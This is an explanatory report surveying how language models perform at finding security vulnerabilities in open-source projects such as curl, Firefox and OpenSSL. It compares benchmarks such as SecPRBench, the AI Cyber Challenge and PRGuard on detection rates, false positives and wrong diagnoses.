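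For the May scan, someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl and sent the maintainers the results. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the model called five vulnerabilities confirmed, but the maintainers found that only one was real, and it was low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty bugs that it didn't present as vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing.

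The November batch came from OSS-Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic scans open-source projects that sign up. Of its 45 claimed vulnerabilities, curl's maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. They considered 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The precision is therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any real bug does. Anthropic's 94.2% also depends on what counts as valid, which outside firms decided rather than maintainers. curl's maintainers had recently become stricter about what they call a vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

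Such reports can also reveal serious flaws. In September, Luna Tong at Anthropic had used the same scanner to find curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. After certain failed uploads, curl kept using memory that it had already released. A malicious server could fill that memory with its own data and, under conditions that Stenberg considers very hard to meet, run its own code on the user's machine. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

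Even correct reports were too much for the team. For each one, somebody has to check the claim, write a fix, find out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory. Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help with this work, but attackers can also read about the flaws before a fixed version is out.

### Two reasons to stop paying for bugs

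The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped accepting new submissions in March 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reported that several software companies had financed the programme since 2012 and that it had paid out more than $1.5 million. About 80% of the money went to people who found flaws and 20% towards fixing them. HackerOne, which runs the programme, said that AI-assisted research was finding flaws faster and in more places, and that the balance between finding and fixing had changed.

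Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) links HackerOne's pause to curl's decision in January and says that Google also stopped accepting AI-generated reports in March. But the two bounties seem to have closed for nearly opposite reasons. Most of the claims submitted to curl's bounty were false, while HackerOne said there were more discoveries than open-source projects could deal with. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, paused its bounty because it had lost its funding, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

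### Why the same technology gave both results

The models improved a lot between the bad reports and the good ones. Mozilla found over ten times more vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview than it had in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But Mozilla also improved its harness over the same period and credits both the harness and the model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the model.

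Testing a finding before reporting it matters at least as much. Agarwal used language models to search seven targets, including OpenSSL, and discarded about 79% of some 171 candidates before reporting anything. More than 80 copies of a model agreed that OpenSSL had one serious flaw, but a single test showed that it didn't exist. Someone who asked one chatbot about OpenSSL and sent in its answer would have had no reason to doubt it. Mozilla's model, by contrast, had to produce a test case.

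Campaigns also differ in who bears the consequences of a wrong report. curl's bounty paid an average of about 1,150 dollars per confirmed vulnerability. With a 5% chance of success, a submission was worth nearly 60 dollars to the sender, who might have spent a few minutes writing a prompt. At that rate, the maintainers had to read 20 reports for every real vulnerability, compared with fewer than seven at the old rate of 15%, and nobody paid them for reading the other 19. AISLE and Anthropic want their findings to be credible, so they have a reason to reject bad ones before reporting them. Mozilla's own engineers lose time if its harness is wrong.

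Bounties can't fully explain the reports curl received. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby and Rails, and their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg suspects that money was a large part of the cause but says he doesn't know why curl suffered more than others. The slop stopped soon after the bounty ended, but better models arrived at about the same time. My guess is that better models and easier testing had more effect than the end of the bounty, since curl kept receiving more and more reports without paying for them.

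### Whether a review would have caught the old bugs

The campaigns show that current models can recognise many flaws that human reviewers missed. But they provide little evidence of how often a model would do so when it reads a change once, so they don't establish that an LLM reviewer would have stopped all these flaws from being merged when the code was new.

One reason is the amount of searching. In a summary of Anthropic's technical post, harshitrathod (2026) says that finding a flaw in 1998 code in the operating system OpenBSD took about 1,000 runs and cost under 20,000 dollars in total. That is less than 20 dollars per run, or about the price of one review by Anthropic's Code Review, so the campaign cost about as much as a thousand reviews.

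Suppose a model has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw in one run, and that the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of k runs finds it is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^k

which is 1% for one run, about 5% for five runs and 95% for 300. A campaign with 300 runs would very probably find this flaw, while a single review would almost certainly miss it. The 1% is invented. Nobody can derive the true figure for OpenBSD from the 1,000 runs, because they may have covered different parts of the system and found other flaws as well.

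More runs also produce more false findings, but the people running a campaign have time to sort through them. Anthropic can leave tens of thousands of candidates unreviewed for months. A developer waiting to merge a change needs an answer in minutes or hours, so an LLM reviewer can't hold a doubtful finding until somebody has time to check it.

The bigger problem is that nobody knows how many flaws the campaigns missed, so their recall can't be calculated. Mozilla expects that Firefox still contains more. For curl, later discoveries give a very rough idea of what one scan can miss. The maintainers had confirmed about 30 vulnerabilities in 2026 by late May, shortly after the Mythos scan, and Stenberg's count for the year had reached 81 by November. Some of the other 50 or so may be in code written after the scan. If half of them were already there in May, the scan found one of about 26, or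 4%. This was one scan of unknown thoroughness, so the model could surely have done better with more runs.

Old code also makes it unclear which review should have caught the flaw. A bug in the video program FFmpeg dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when a developer reorganised the code. The decoder divides each video frame into numbered slices and uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". A frame with 65,536 slices contains a real slice with that number, so the decoder confuses the two and writes outside its memory. A reviewer in 2003 could only have pointed out an odd choice of number that was still harmless. The reviewer in 2010 would have had to notice that the reorganisation made that choice dangerous, and the line containing it may not have been in the diff.

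Review also has advantages, because a diff is far smaller than a browser and its author still remembers what the change was meant to do. Mozilla plans to scan changes as they enter the code and expects this to work at least as well as scanning whole files. That forecast is plausible, but the models in the Airbnb test all scored lower as reviewers than as bug finders. Mozilla also currently tells the model that the code contains a bug. This is quite likely to be true of a 20-year-old browser file but is false for most changes, so the harness would have to reject many more wrong suggestions for each correct one.

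curl already has some experience with LLM reviewers. It uses GitHub's Copilot and a tool from Augment Code on pull requests, in addition to human reviewers. Stenberg considers the human reviews much better overall. But when a change is complicated and the humans can't find anything else wrong with it, the tools often still find an issue or two, and he says that these are usually worth fixing before the merge. He doesn't say how many of them are vulnerabilities.

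## Detection rates on real changes that introduced vulnerabilities

Stenberg's experience with LLM reviewers on curl doesn't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities were in the changes they reviewed. Each of the 265 changes in SecPRBench, which Yang and colleagues released in October 2026, is known to contain one. The changes come from nine widely used projects written in C, C++ or Rust, including Firefox, OpenSSL, SQLite and curl. The projects had merged each change before anyone reported its vulnerability. Of the eight models tested, the weakest found 32.5% of the vulnerabilities, while Grok 4.6 found 78.1%.

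### What earlier tests left out

*An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on 534 source files from OpenStack, a cloud computing system, and Qt, a toolkit for graphical programs. Human reviewers had commented on a security defect in each file, and the models had to find the same defects. The models did better than static analysers, with DeepSeek-R1 first and GPT-4 second. But they were given single files rather than whole changes, which were too long for most models at the time. The answers came from the human comments, so the test included only defects that human reviewers had caught, and a second reviewer is most useful for the ones they miss.

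Other researchers started from publicly recorded vulnerabilities. In PrimeVul, by Ding and others, the model is given a vulnerable function or its repaired version and must label it as vulnerable or not. JitVul, by Yildiz and others, uses functions from 879 recorded vulnerabilities and takes each vulnerable version from the change that introduced the vulnerability. Yang and colleagues object that models often label functions correctly for the wrong reasons. A single function, like a diff, may also leave out code needed to tell whether it is vulnerable.

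Tests on whole pull requests are closer to real review, but most of them create the vulnerable change by undoing all or part of a later fix. Undoing the Heartbleed fix would produce a short diff that deletes a bounds check, which is easy to notice. The real change added the whole heartbeat feature without the check. SecPRBench uses the original changes, including any unrelated edits.

### Tracing a flaw to its introducing change

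Security advisories usually identify the change that fixed a vulnerability but not the one that introduced it. The standard automatic method for finding the introducing change looks up which earlier change last edited the lines that the fix modified. But the change it finds may only have reformatted the code or moved it from another file. The method also has no old lines to look up when the fix only adds a missing check.

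These errors are common. *VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 307 changes that were supposed to have introduced vulnerabilities, most of them from published datasets, and kept only 111. Most often, the label pointed to the last change to the line instead of the one that made it vulnerable. A benchmark that used such labels without checking them would often penalise a reviewer for finding nothing wrong with a harmless change.

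Yang and colleagues had a language-model agent trace each flaw through the project's history to find the change that introduced it. To check the agent's answer, they ran the same proof of concept on three versions of the program: one from just before the identified change, one from just after it, and one with the later repair added. The failure had to appear only in the second version. Its absence from the first is evidence that the change introduced the flaw, and its absence from the third is evidence that the proof of concept triggers this flaw and not another one. Of the 265 cases, 217 passed these mechanical checks.

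Human adjudicators decided the other 48 cases. In one Firefox case, two threads could use the same piece of text at the same time. The test run reached the relevant code without an error, which is common for flaws that depend on timing, so the adjudicators compared the source code with the repair. Seven cases are exceptions because the flaw existed before the change, which was a developer's failed attempt to repair it. One attempted repair in SQLite checked for 30 bytes where the code needed 46. These seven cases test whether a reviewer notices that a fix doesn't work.

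The model under test receives the diff, the commit message and the repository, but no hint about the flaw. It can't use the web or see the project's history. Half of the changes touch four files or fewer, and none touches more than 30.

### How an LLM judge grades the answers

The models answer in prose, so Yang and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to judge whether an answer describes the known flaw. The judge is given a reference explanation based on the public records. It writes three to six conditions that distinguish this flaw from similar ones, such as what triggers it and which check is missing. It then looks for a finding that meets them and confirms that the flaw is present in the code under review. A finding can use different words or cite a different line, but it has to explain the cause.

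Counting any finding in the right file as a detection would be much less informative. Yang and colleagues also had the models review a repaired version of each change, and about 75% of these reviews still had at least one finding in a file that had held the flaw. The judge credited only 63% of the reviews of the vulnerable versions, so grading by file would have given the repaired versions a higher score than the judge gave the vulnerable ones.

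Opus 5.5 was also one of the eight models under test, so it judged its own answers. Yang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the two agreed on 96.9% of the non-empty reports. They disagreed on seven of Opus 5.5's own reports, with Opus 5.5 more generous on four and stricter on three. This is some evidence against favouritism towards itself, but both judges come from Anthropic, and another Anthropic model drafted most of the reference explanations, so the comparison wouldn't reveal a bias that these models share.

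The researchers also checked 50 verdicts by hand. They agreed with the judges in all 25 cases where the two judges gave the same verdict, and with Opus 5.5 in 21 of the 25 where the judges differed. This is a small sample. If one in ten of the shared verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 25 would still contain no errors about 7% of the time.

### Results for eight models

| Model | Recall | First finding is right | Findings per review | Cost per review | Minutes |
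|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | 46–56% | 3.1 | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | 45–57% | 3.1 | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | 50–58% | 3.6 | $4.99 | 20.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 47–55% | 2.6 | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | 41–48% | 2.2 | $0.83 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 55.8% | 44–46% | 1.7 | $0.74 | 2.7 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | 43–46% | 1.6 | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | 20–27% | 2.2 | $3.33 | 11.5 |

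The third column gives ranges because the judge didn't always say which finding it had credited.

The top four models are statistically tied. Grok 4.6 found only 11 more flaws than Opus 5.5, and each model reviewed each change only once, so a second run could easily change the order. The gap between these four and the other four models is too large to be chance. The comparison between OpenAI's models and the rest is less reliable because the two groups ran in different harnesses with different prompts. OpenAI's models had to limit their findings to the changed files, while the others had instructions to report every plausible failure.

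Under the same conditions, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed four that GPT-5.6 sol found. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, so this improvement took about three months. A developer who read only the first finding of each review would have noticed less improvement, since the two models' ranges in the third column overlap.

The models differ mainly on the harder flaws. Yang and colleagues call a flaw contested if one to three of the other seven models found it. The top four models found 48% to 57% of contested flaws, the next three found 10% to 19%, and MiniMax M3 found 5%. Every model except MiniMax M3 found at least 90% of the flaws that nearly all the others found.

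Price did not predict recall well. GLM 5.3 cost about eleven times as much per review as Opus 5.5 and found two more flaws. A team would also pay to review sound changes. Suppose again that 2% of changes are vulnerable, and that reviewing a sound change costs as much as reviewing a vulnerable one. The fees per vulnerability found would then be about 30 dollars with Opus 5.5, 205 dollars with Grok 4.6 and 2 dollars with GPT-6 luna. With the cheaper models, the time developers spend reading findings would probably cost more than the fees. Even on repaired versions of the changes, GPT-6 luna reported at least one finding in 63% of its reviews and Opus 5.5 in 85%.

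Some of the models' training data may have included descriptions of these flaws. The projects published the repairs between January 2025 and June 2026, and the training data of Grok 4.6 and Opus 5.5 runs to June 2026. For five other models, Yang and colleagues could compare flaws repaired before and after the model's knowledge cutoff. When they adjusted for the mix of cases, recall on the later flaws was 7 to 10 points lower for four models and 3 points higher for GPT-6 sol. All five differences could be due to chance, but the margins of error are wide enough that memorization could still account for a good part of some scores.

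### The 23 flaws that every model missed

Together, the eight models found 242 of the 265 flaws, or 91.3%. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol and GLM 5.3 found 238 of these between them, and the other five models found only four more.

All eight models missed 23 of the flaws in the collection. If they missed flaws independently, the chance of all eight missing a given flaw would be the product of their miss rates, about 0.02%, or an expected 0.05 flaws in the whole collection. The models tend to miss the same flaws, though some of the 23 may also reflect a mistake by the judge or an overly strict reference, which Yang and colleagues can't rule out. A second LLM reviewer therefore adds much less protection than its own recall would suggest.

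At least four models reported findings on nearly all of these 23 changes, but none of the findings explained the known flaw.

### Right file, wrong flaw

The model almost always opened a file that held the flaw. In 68% of misses, it reported a problem in such a file but described a different mechanism. In 22%, it reported nothing, and in 9%, it reported only problems in other files.

In the 68% of misses where the model reported a finding in the right file, the match is only weak evidence that it nearly found the flaw. The diff almost always includes that file, and most diffs contain only a few files, so a finding can be in the right one by chance. About half of these findings name the right function, which is stronger evidence that the model was close. Yang and colleagues didn't recheck the rejected findings, so some may also describe other real problems.

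Li and colleagues found a similar gap between reading code and using it. They marked the code that a reviewer needs to recognise each of their 111 flaws, then compared how much of it seven models opened with how much they later cited as evidence. GPT-5.5 cited the most, at 36% of the marked code, after opening 73%. Qwen3-Coder-Next opened 86% and cited 13%. A model may understand a line without citing it, but the developer then has to find that line to check the claim.

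Having the right context helps a lot. GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27.0% of attempts when it saw only the diff, and in 75.1% when it also received the marked code. But people who already knew the flaw had chosen that code, whereas a reviewer would have to find it in the whole repository.

### A nine-line change to curl

CVE-2026-3805, a flaw in curl, is a good example of a wrong diagnosis in the right place. curl can fetch files over SMB, the protocol that Windows uses for shared folders. A nine-line change to the SMB code made each request keep a pointer to its file path instead of its own copy. The path itself was in memory that belonged to the connection. rat5ak (2026), in *CVE-2026-3805*, reported what happens when a user then fetches a second file from the same host. In simplified form:

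```
create a new connection, with the path in its memory
make the request point to that path
find an older connection that can be reused
free the new connection and its memory
measure the path's length and copy it into the message
```

The last line reads memory the program has already freed. The copied data goes to the server and could in principle include private information. According to curl's *CVE-2026-3805* (2026), the flaw is extremely hard to exploit, and the maintainers rated it medium severity. It was in every version from 8.13.0 to 8.18.0.

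All eight models reported a problem in the right file. Four reported a memory leak, meaning that the program never released the memory, when it actually released it too early. OpenAI's three models called the line a logic bug. GLM 5.3 correctly reported that the path was in memory owned by the connection, but described this as a leak that might become dangerous later. Sonnet 4.6 gave GLM 5.3 credit for this answer, but Opus 5.5 didn't. Yang and colleagues agreed with Opus 5.5.

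That seems right, though a little harsh because GLM's comment would have drawn a developer's attention to the right pointer. But a developer who believed the memory leaked might have added code to release it again, which wouldn't have fixed the flaw and could have made it worse.

To diagnose the flaw correctly, a reviewer has to know that curl creates a connection and then discards it if an older one can be reused. The nine changed lines look reasonable without that knowledge.

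### Which kinds of flaw are harder

| Kind of flaw | Cases | Average recall of the eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 125 | 73% | 86% |
| Integer overflow | 44 | 63% | 84% |
| Logic error | 86 | 51% | 70% |
| Concurrency | 10 | 44% | 60% |

Logic errors, where the code does the wrong thing without breaking a general rule about memory or numbers, account for 13 of the 23 flaws that every model missed. They are probably harder to catch because a reviewer has to know what the program is supposed to do. Memory flaws follow fewer patterns, and using memory after releasing it is wrong in any program. V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, accounts for part of the difference because it has about a third of the logic errors and the lowest average recall of the nine projects, at 45%. Outside V8, every model still did worse on logic errors, by 4 to 22 points. The ten concurrency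 flaws, in which the outcome depends on the timing of parallel operations, are too few to say much about.

Flaws that involve several files are also harder to catch. Average recall was 70% when one file was enough to explain the flaw and 39% when the explanation needed five or more. Recall still fell from 59% to 39% among changes to six or more files, and the total size of the change was only weakly related to recall, so size doesn't fully explain the drop.

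How long a flaw had stayed in the code made no clear difference to whether models caught it. A flaw can survive for years because few people reread that part of the program, so older flaws aren't necessarily harder for models to find.

### Two security harnesses

Yang and colleagues also ran two of the models in harnesses designed for security work. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall from 55.8% to 47.5% and cost about five times as much per review. Anthropic's Defending Code harness raised Opus 5.5's recall from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it finished.

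The plain model found 31 flaws that the Codex Security harness missed, and the harness reported nothing at all on 21 of those changes. The harness found nine others that the plain model missed. Its rules restrict the review to the diff and the code that directly supports it. This restriction could make the harness more useful on ordinary changes, most of which are sound, if the findings it excludes are mostly false. SecPRBench can't show whether they are, because it doesn't measure precision. The repaired versions can't be used to measure how often a reviewer would wrongly block a sound change, because they are known only to be free of one particular flaw.

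The Defending Code harness reported an average of 8.4 findings per change, compared with 2.5 for Opus 5.5 alone. It found all ten concurrency flaws, while no model alone found more than six. But its first finding was probably correct no more often than without the harness, so a developer would have to read much further through the findings to benefit. The median cost rose from $0.35 to $3.65, and the median time rose from about one minute to nearly eight.

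Instructions can affect recall even more. *Detecting Vulnerability-Inducing Commits via Multi-Stage Reasoning with LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested whether DeepSeek-V3.2 could identify changes that had introduced a vulnerability. When prompted to reason step by step, the model had a precision of 86% but a recall of only 6%, giving an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of about 11%. A harness that divided the work into several stages raised the same model's F1 score to 57%. Low recall can therefore result from too high a threshold for reporting flaws rather than an inability to recognise them.

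### Application code at Airbnb

All nine projects in SecPRBench are systems software, and nearly half of the flaws concern memory safety. Web applications mostly use languages that manage memory automatically, and their flaws are more often missing access checks. The Airbnb test is a useful comparison, though it is small and used older models. After Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri improved the prompts, GPT-5.5 found 57% of the vulnerabilities in the 40 pull requests that had introduced them, up from 52.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 72%, so the true rate could be well below that of SecPRBench's leading models or almost equal to it. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri also warn that the new prompts may fit these cases too closely.

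One test excludes flaws that took more than one pull request to create, and SecPRBench ties each flaw to one change. Neither therefore measures how well a reviewer catches flaws that build up over several changes, which are probably harder to catch. For example, one developer may add vulnerable code that is switched off, and another may later switch it on, though neither change is dangerous alone.

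### Planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge

Planting flaws is another way to know where they are. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, did this in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and repaired 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to produce an input that made the program fail, so a vague theory about the right function didn't count.

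The organisers had put 30 of the flaws into code changes and the other 33 into whole code bases. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later ran an ordinary fuzzer on all 63 under favourable conditions, and it found 34. The teams' systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, 15 of them in code changes. Zhang and colleagues attribute these 22 finds mainly to the language models. For code changes, the systems could see from the diff where to look, and the models could then work out an input that the fuzzer was unlikely to produce, such as a valid spreadsheet or a path hidden by URL encoding.

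Seven of the nine flaws that the teams missed also escaped the fuzzer. Two were in curl and required an input that would survive encryption or a series of bit operations, which the models kept getting wrong. The other five were in Java programs. In PDFBox, which processes PDF files, one easily triggered flaw kept stopping the program before the systems could reach deeper ones. The fuzzer found the remaining two of the nine. Zhang and colleagues blame misses like these mainly on engineering problems, such as an unusual build process or a full disk. Two of the three highest-placed systems stopped working partway through the final.

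The 86% is a combined result for seven systems, so the closest figure in SecPRBench is the 91.3% for all eight models together, not the 78.1% for Grok 4.6. Even that comparison is loose, because the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on historical ones, and a few were artificial backdoors marked with the word "flag". They also made some flaws easy to find so that they could test the repairs.

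The systems also found accidental flaws in the same programs. DARPA counted 18 shortly after the final, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. The number of accidental flaws the systems missed is unknown.

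## False positives and wrong diagnoses in controlled tests

SecPRBench and the AI Cyber Challenge measured how many known flaws a model finds, but their results provide little information about false positives. These are harder to count than misses because a researcher needs code known to have no flaws, rather than just one known flaw, and nobody can certify that a sizable program has none.

Even confirming that code is vulnerable is hard. *VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) checked all 35,849 functions that three popular datasets label as vulnerable. Its language-model agents rebuilt the old version of each program, tried to trigger the flaw, and then ran the same input on the repaired version. They confirmed 57.2% of the labels, corrected 19.0%, couldn't decide on 22.3%, and failed to test the rest properly. Many of the wrong labels came from labeling a function as vulnerable whenever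 a security patch had changed it.

Zhang and Chen don't treat the undecided functions as sound, because the agents may have tried the wrong inputs or looked for the wrong symptom. The same caution applies to any code labelled clean in a benchmark because nobody has found a flaw in it. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes a benchmark in which, for one recorded vulnerability in six, the code supplied isn't enough to tell whether it is vulnerable.

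A finding that doesn't match the expected answer may still be real, as in the Airbnb test. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on a Linux kernel flaw he had already found by hand. One of the model's reports described a different flaw, which turned out to be a previously unknown vulnerability.

Checking every finding by hand measures precision without requiring clean code, but it doesn't measure the false positive rate. Semgrep, which sells a static analyser, took this approach in an early study, *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), using models that are now old. Its researchers had the two agents search 11 large Python web applications, then checked all the findings. Claude Code reported 330 findings, of which 46 were real (14%), and Codex reported 115, of which 21 were real (18%). Semgrep calls these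 percentages "true positive rates", but they are precision.

Semgrep probably increased the number of false positives by telling the agent that someone had reported several vulnerabilities of a given type and asking it to find them all. The results also varied a lot between applications. All ten of Claude Code's findings about missing ownership checks were right in one application, but all seven of its findings in another were wrong. Many such findings looked correct until the researchers tried them on the running program.

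Checking every finding soon becomes too much work for a small team. Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, collected more than 1,600 findings from six models and couldn't check them all, so they report detection rates but not precision. It takes less work to repair a known flaw, show the reviewer the repaired change and count a false positive if the reviewer blocks it.

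### Vulnerable changes and repaired controls

MalPR-Bench, which *From Verdict to Diagnosis* introduced in August 2026, uses this method. It has 89 vulnerable changes and 50 repaired controls from 44 repositories. The authors call the vulnerable changes malicious, because they assume that an attacker may have written the pull request. But most of the changes derive from published fixes for flaws that were presumably accidental:

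| Source of the change | Vulnerable | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| An incomplete fix that a later patch completed | 33 | 6 |
| A published fix with one check left out | 7 | 7 |
| A published fix reversed, so that the change removes a check | 37 | 37 |
| A flaw that the authors' own reviewer found in a real project | 12 | 0 |

The PRGuard study used 14 of the 33 incomplete fixes to develop its reviewer and kept the other 75 vulnerable changes for testing. It drew the 44 cases with a missing or removed check from 3,688 security advisories, keeping only web software with authorization flaws, so the results may not apply to memory flaws.

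Each case comes with a fixed description of the flaw and the facts that prove it. Reviews are scored separately on verdict, identification and evidence. The verdict is right if the reviewer blocks the vulnerable change. For identification, the reviewer must name the affected behaviour, the missing or broken condition, and the consequence, so "authorization issue" alone is not enough. For evidence, the reviewer must support the right diagnosis with the relevant code. Two language models graded the reviews without knowing which system had written them. Two people settled the models' disagreements and checked some of the grades on which they agreed.

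One case shows why a correct verdict isn't enough. An automation platform added a way to resume a paused run of an AI agent. In simplified form, the code did this:

```
check that the user may access the project in the URL
find the run whose number is in the request
resume that run
```

One change let a user who had the number of another project's run resume it and read its conversation, because the code didn't check that the run belonged to the project. CodeRabbit, a commercial LLM reviewer, blocked the change over a different problem, a secret that might appear in the user's browser. A developer who fixed only that problem would have left the run open to other projects.

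### Blocks for the wrong reason

A comparison of CodeRabbit and PRGuard used 31 of the vulnerable changes. A CodeRabbit review counted as a block if it had a security finding rated critical or major. PRGuard ran with DeepSeek v4-pro, an open-weight model.

| Cases | CodeRabbit blocked | CodeRabbit identified the flaw | PRGuard blocked | PRGuard identified the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 24 | 16 | 22 | 22 |
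| A required check was absent (14) | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Other flaws (17) | 15 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Found by PRGuard (12) | 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| From project histories (19) | 14 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

CodeRabbit gave the wrong reason for 8 of its 24 blocks. It would have come out slightly ahead if the test had scored only verdicts.

The last two rows of the table make PRGuard's advantage much less convincing. PRGuard itself had found 12 of the 31 flaws, and its whole lead in identification comes from those 12. The two reviewers identified the same number of the other 19. CodeRabbit did slightly better on those 19 at combining a block, the right diagnosis and sufficient evidence, with 12 such reviews to PRGuard's 9.

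The paper acknowledges that the 12 cases favour the version of PRGuard that found them, which used GPT-5.5. It treats the DeepSeek version as independent, but both versions share prompts, steps and rules for fetching code, so they probably tend to find the same flaws. The comparison is better evidence that wrong diagnoses occur than that PRGuard is the better reviewer. How often they occur is also uncertain, because 6 of CodeRabbit's 10 blocks on PRGuard's own discoveries were for the wrong reason, compared with only 2 of its 14 blocks on the other cases.

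A missing check, as in Heartbleed, leaves no faulty line to point to, so the reviewer often has to compare the code with a similar function that has the check. CodeRabbit identified 16 of 24 flaws when the proof was in the files that the change touched, but none of seven when it was in other files.

Letting a model search the whole repository didn't solve this. OpenAI's Codex agent reviewed seven vulnerable changes, twice each. In three cases, the proof of the flaw was in similar code with no direct connection to the change. Codex blocked those changes in four of six runs but never identified the flaw. In the other four cases, where the proof was in a file the change touched, it identified three of the flaws. The sample is tiny, and the cases were chosen deliberately.

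CodeQL, a static analyser, identified none of the flaws in the 21 cases that its rules could cover. It blocked one case, but for the wrong reason.

### Four or five false blocks among 50 controls

PRGuard wrongly blocked five of the 50 controls with GPT-5.5 (a 10% false positive rate) and four with DeepSeek (8%). With so few controls, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 3% to 22% for GPT-5.5 and 2% to 19% for DeepSeek.

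The uncertainty in the false positive rate matters a lot when vulnerable changes are rare. With GPT-5.5, PRGuard blocked 43 of the 63 vulnerable test changes that it hadn't found itself, or 68%. If 2% of changes were vulnerable and the detection and false positive rates stayed the same, about 12% of its blocks would be on vulnerable changes. Across the confidence interval for the false positive rate, that share would range from 6% to 30%. Some of the blocks on vulnerable changes would still have the wrong diagnosis.

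However, the controls are all security fixes rather than typical changes, so they touch code that a reviewer is likely to flag. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026) tested models on a related task, distinguishing security fixes from other changes. The models tended to flag harmless changes that had familiar signs of security work. PRGuard might therefore block ordinary changes less often than it blocks the controls. The controls may also contain other flaws, as SecPRBench's repaired versions may, so some of the blocks may have been correct.

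CodeRabbit reviewed only six of the controls and blocked none. A reviewer that wrongly blocked a third of all sound changes would still pass all six about 9% of the time, so the test can't show which of the two products raises fewer false alarms.

### Checking a finding against the repository

PRGuard is designed to separate suspecting a flaw from establishing it. It reviews a change in these steps:

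1. An ordinary program, with no language model, collects code related to the change, such as the callers of the changed functions and similar functions elsewhere.
2. The model describes what the change does. It doesn't suggest a flaw yet, and it marks anything the code doesn't establish as unknown.
3. PRGuard compares the description with 21 known kinds of mistake, which the authors drew from their 14 development cases. If one matches, it may fetch more code.
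4. The model proposes specific flaws and explains how an attacker could exploit each one.
5. In a separate call, the model checks each proposal against the code. It can validate, downgrade or reject the proposal, but it can't replace it with a new one.
6. A fixed rule sets the verdict. Any validated flaw leads to a block, a downgraded one leads to a comment, and otherwise PRGuard approves the change.

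The model then writes the review but can't change the verdict. A suspicion that the model can't support therefore doesn't block the merge.

The loss of recall is clearest for the 37 changes that remove a check. With GPT-5.5, PRGuard identified the flaw in all 37 but supplied enough evidence in only 26 and blocked only 26. The review still mentions the other 11 flaws, so they aren't necessarily missed, but a developer could merge those changes anyway. With DeepSeek, PRGuard also identified all 37 flaws and blocked 33 of the changes.

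The benefit is less clear, because the paper doesn't report how many controls PRGuard would block without the checking step. It does test how much the additional code helps on the 19 cases from project histories. Given only the diff, PRGuard with GPT-5.5 identified 13 flaws and proved 6, while the full system identified 14 and proved 12. The two versions differed in several ways, but the results suggest that related code helps a model more with proving a flaw than with identifying it.

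### Asking other models to refute a finding

A reviewer can also ask other copies of the model to refute a finding. Agarwal did this in the search that discarded about 79% of its candidates. In the final form of the method, one copy argues that the flaw is real while two others try to refute it. The two critics see the claim but not the arguments for it, so they don't just follow the same reasoning. Candidates that survive go through a second round with more copies on each side, then a practical test and a review by a model from a different family. The first round removed about 63% of the candidates, and the second removed about 42% of the rest.

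The method took this form partly because of a false alarm in OpenSSL. OpenSSL can decrypt messages in a format called CMS. The sender encrypts the text with a one-time key, then pads that key in a fixed pattern and encrypts it for the recipient. If the recipient's program responds differently to valid and invalid padding, it has a flaw called a padding oracle. An attacker can send the program many altered copies of a message and use its responses to work out what the message says.

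The agents believed they had found a flaw in OpenSSL that would let an attacker tell valid padding from invalid padding. They reasoned that valid padding gives OpenSSL the real key, so decryption works, while invalid padding makes it fail. But this is true only of the original message. In an altered message, even valid padding produces a wrong key, so decryption fails just as it does with invalid padding. A fresh copy of the model compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The two cases with a wrong key returned identical values, so the attacker would have learned nothing.

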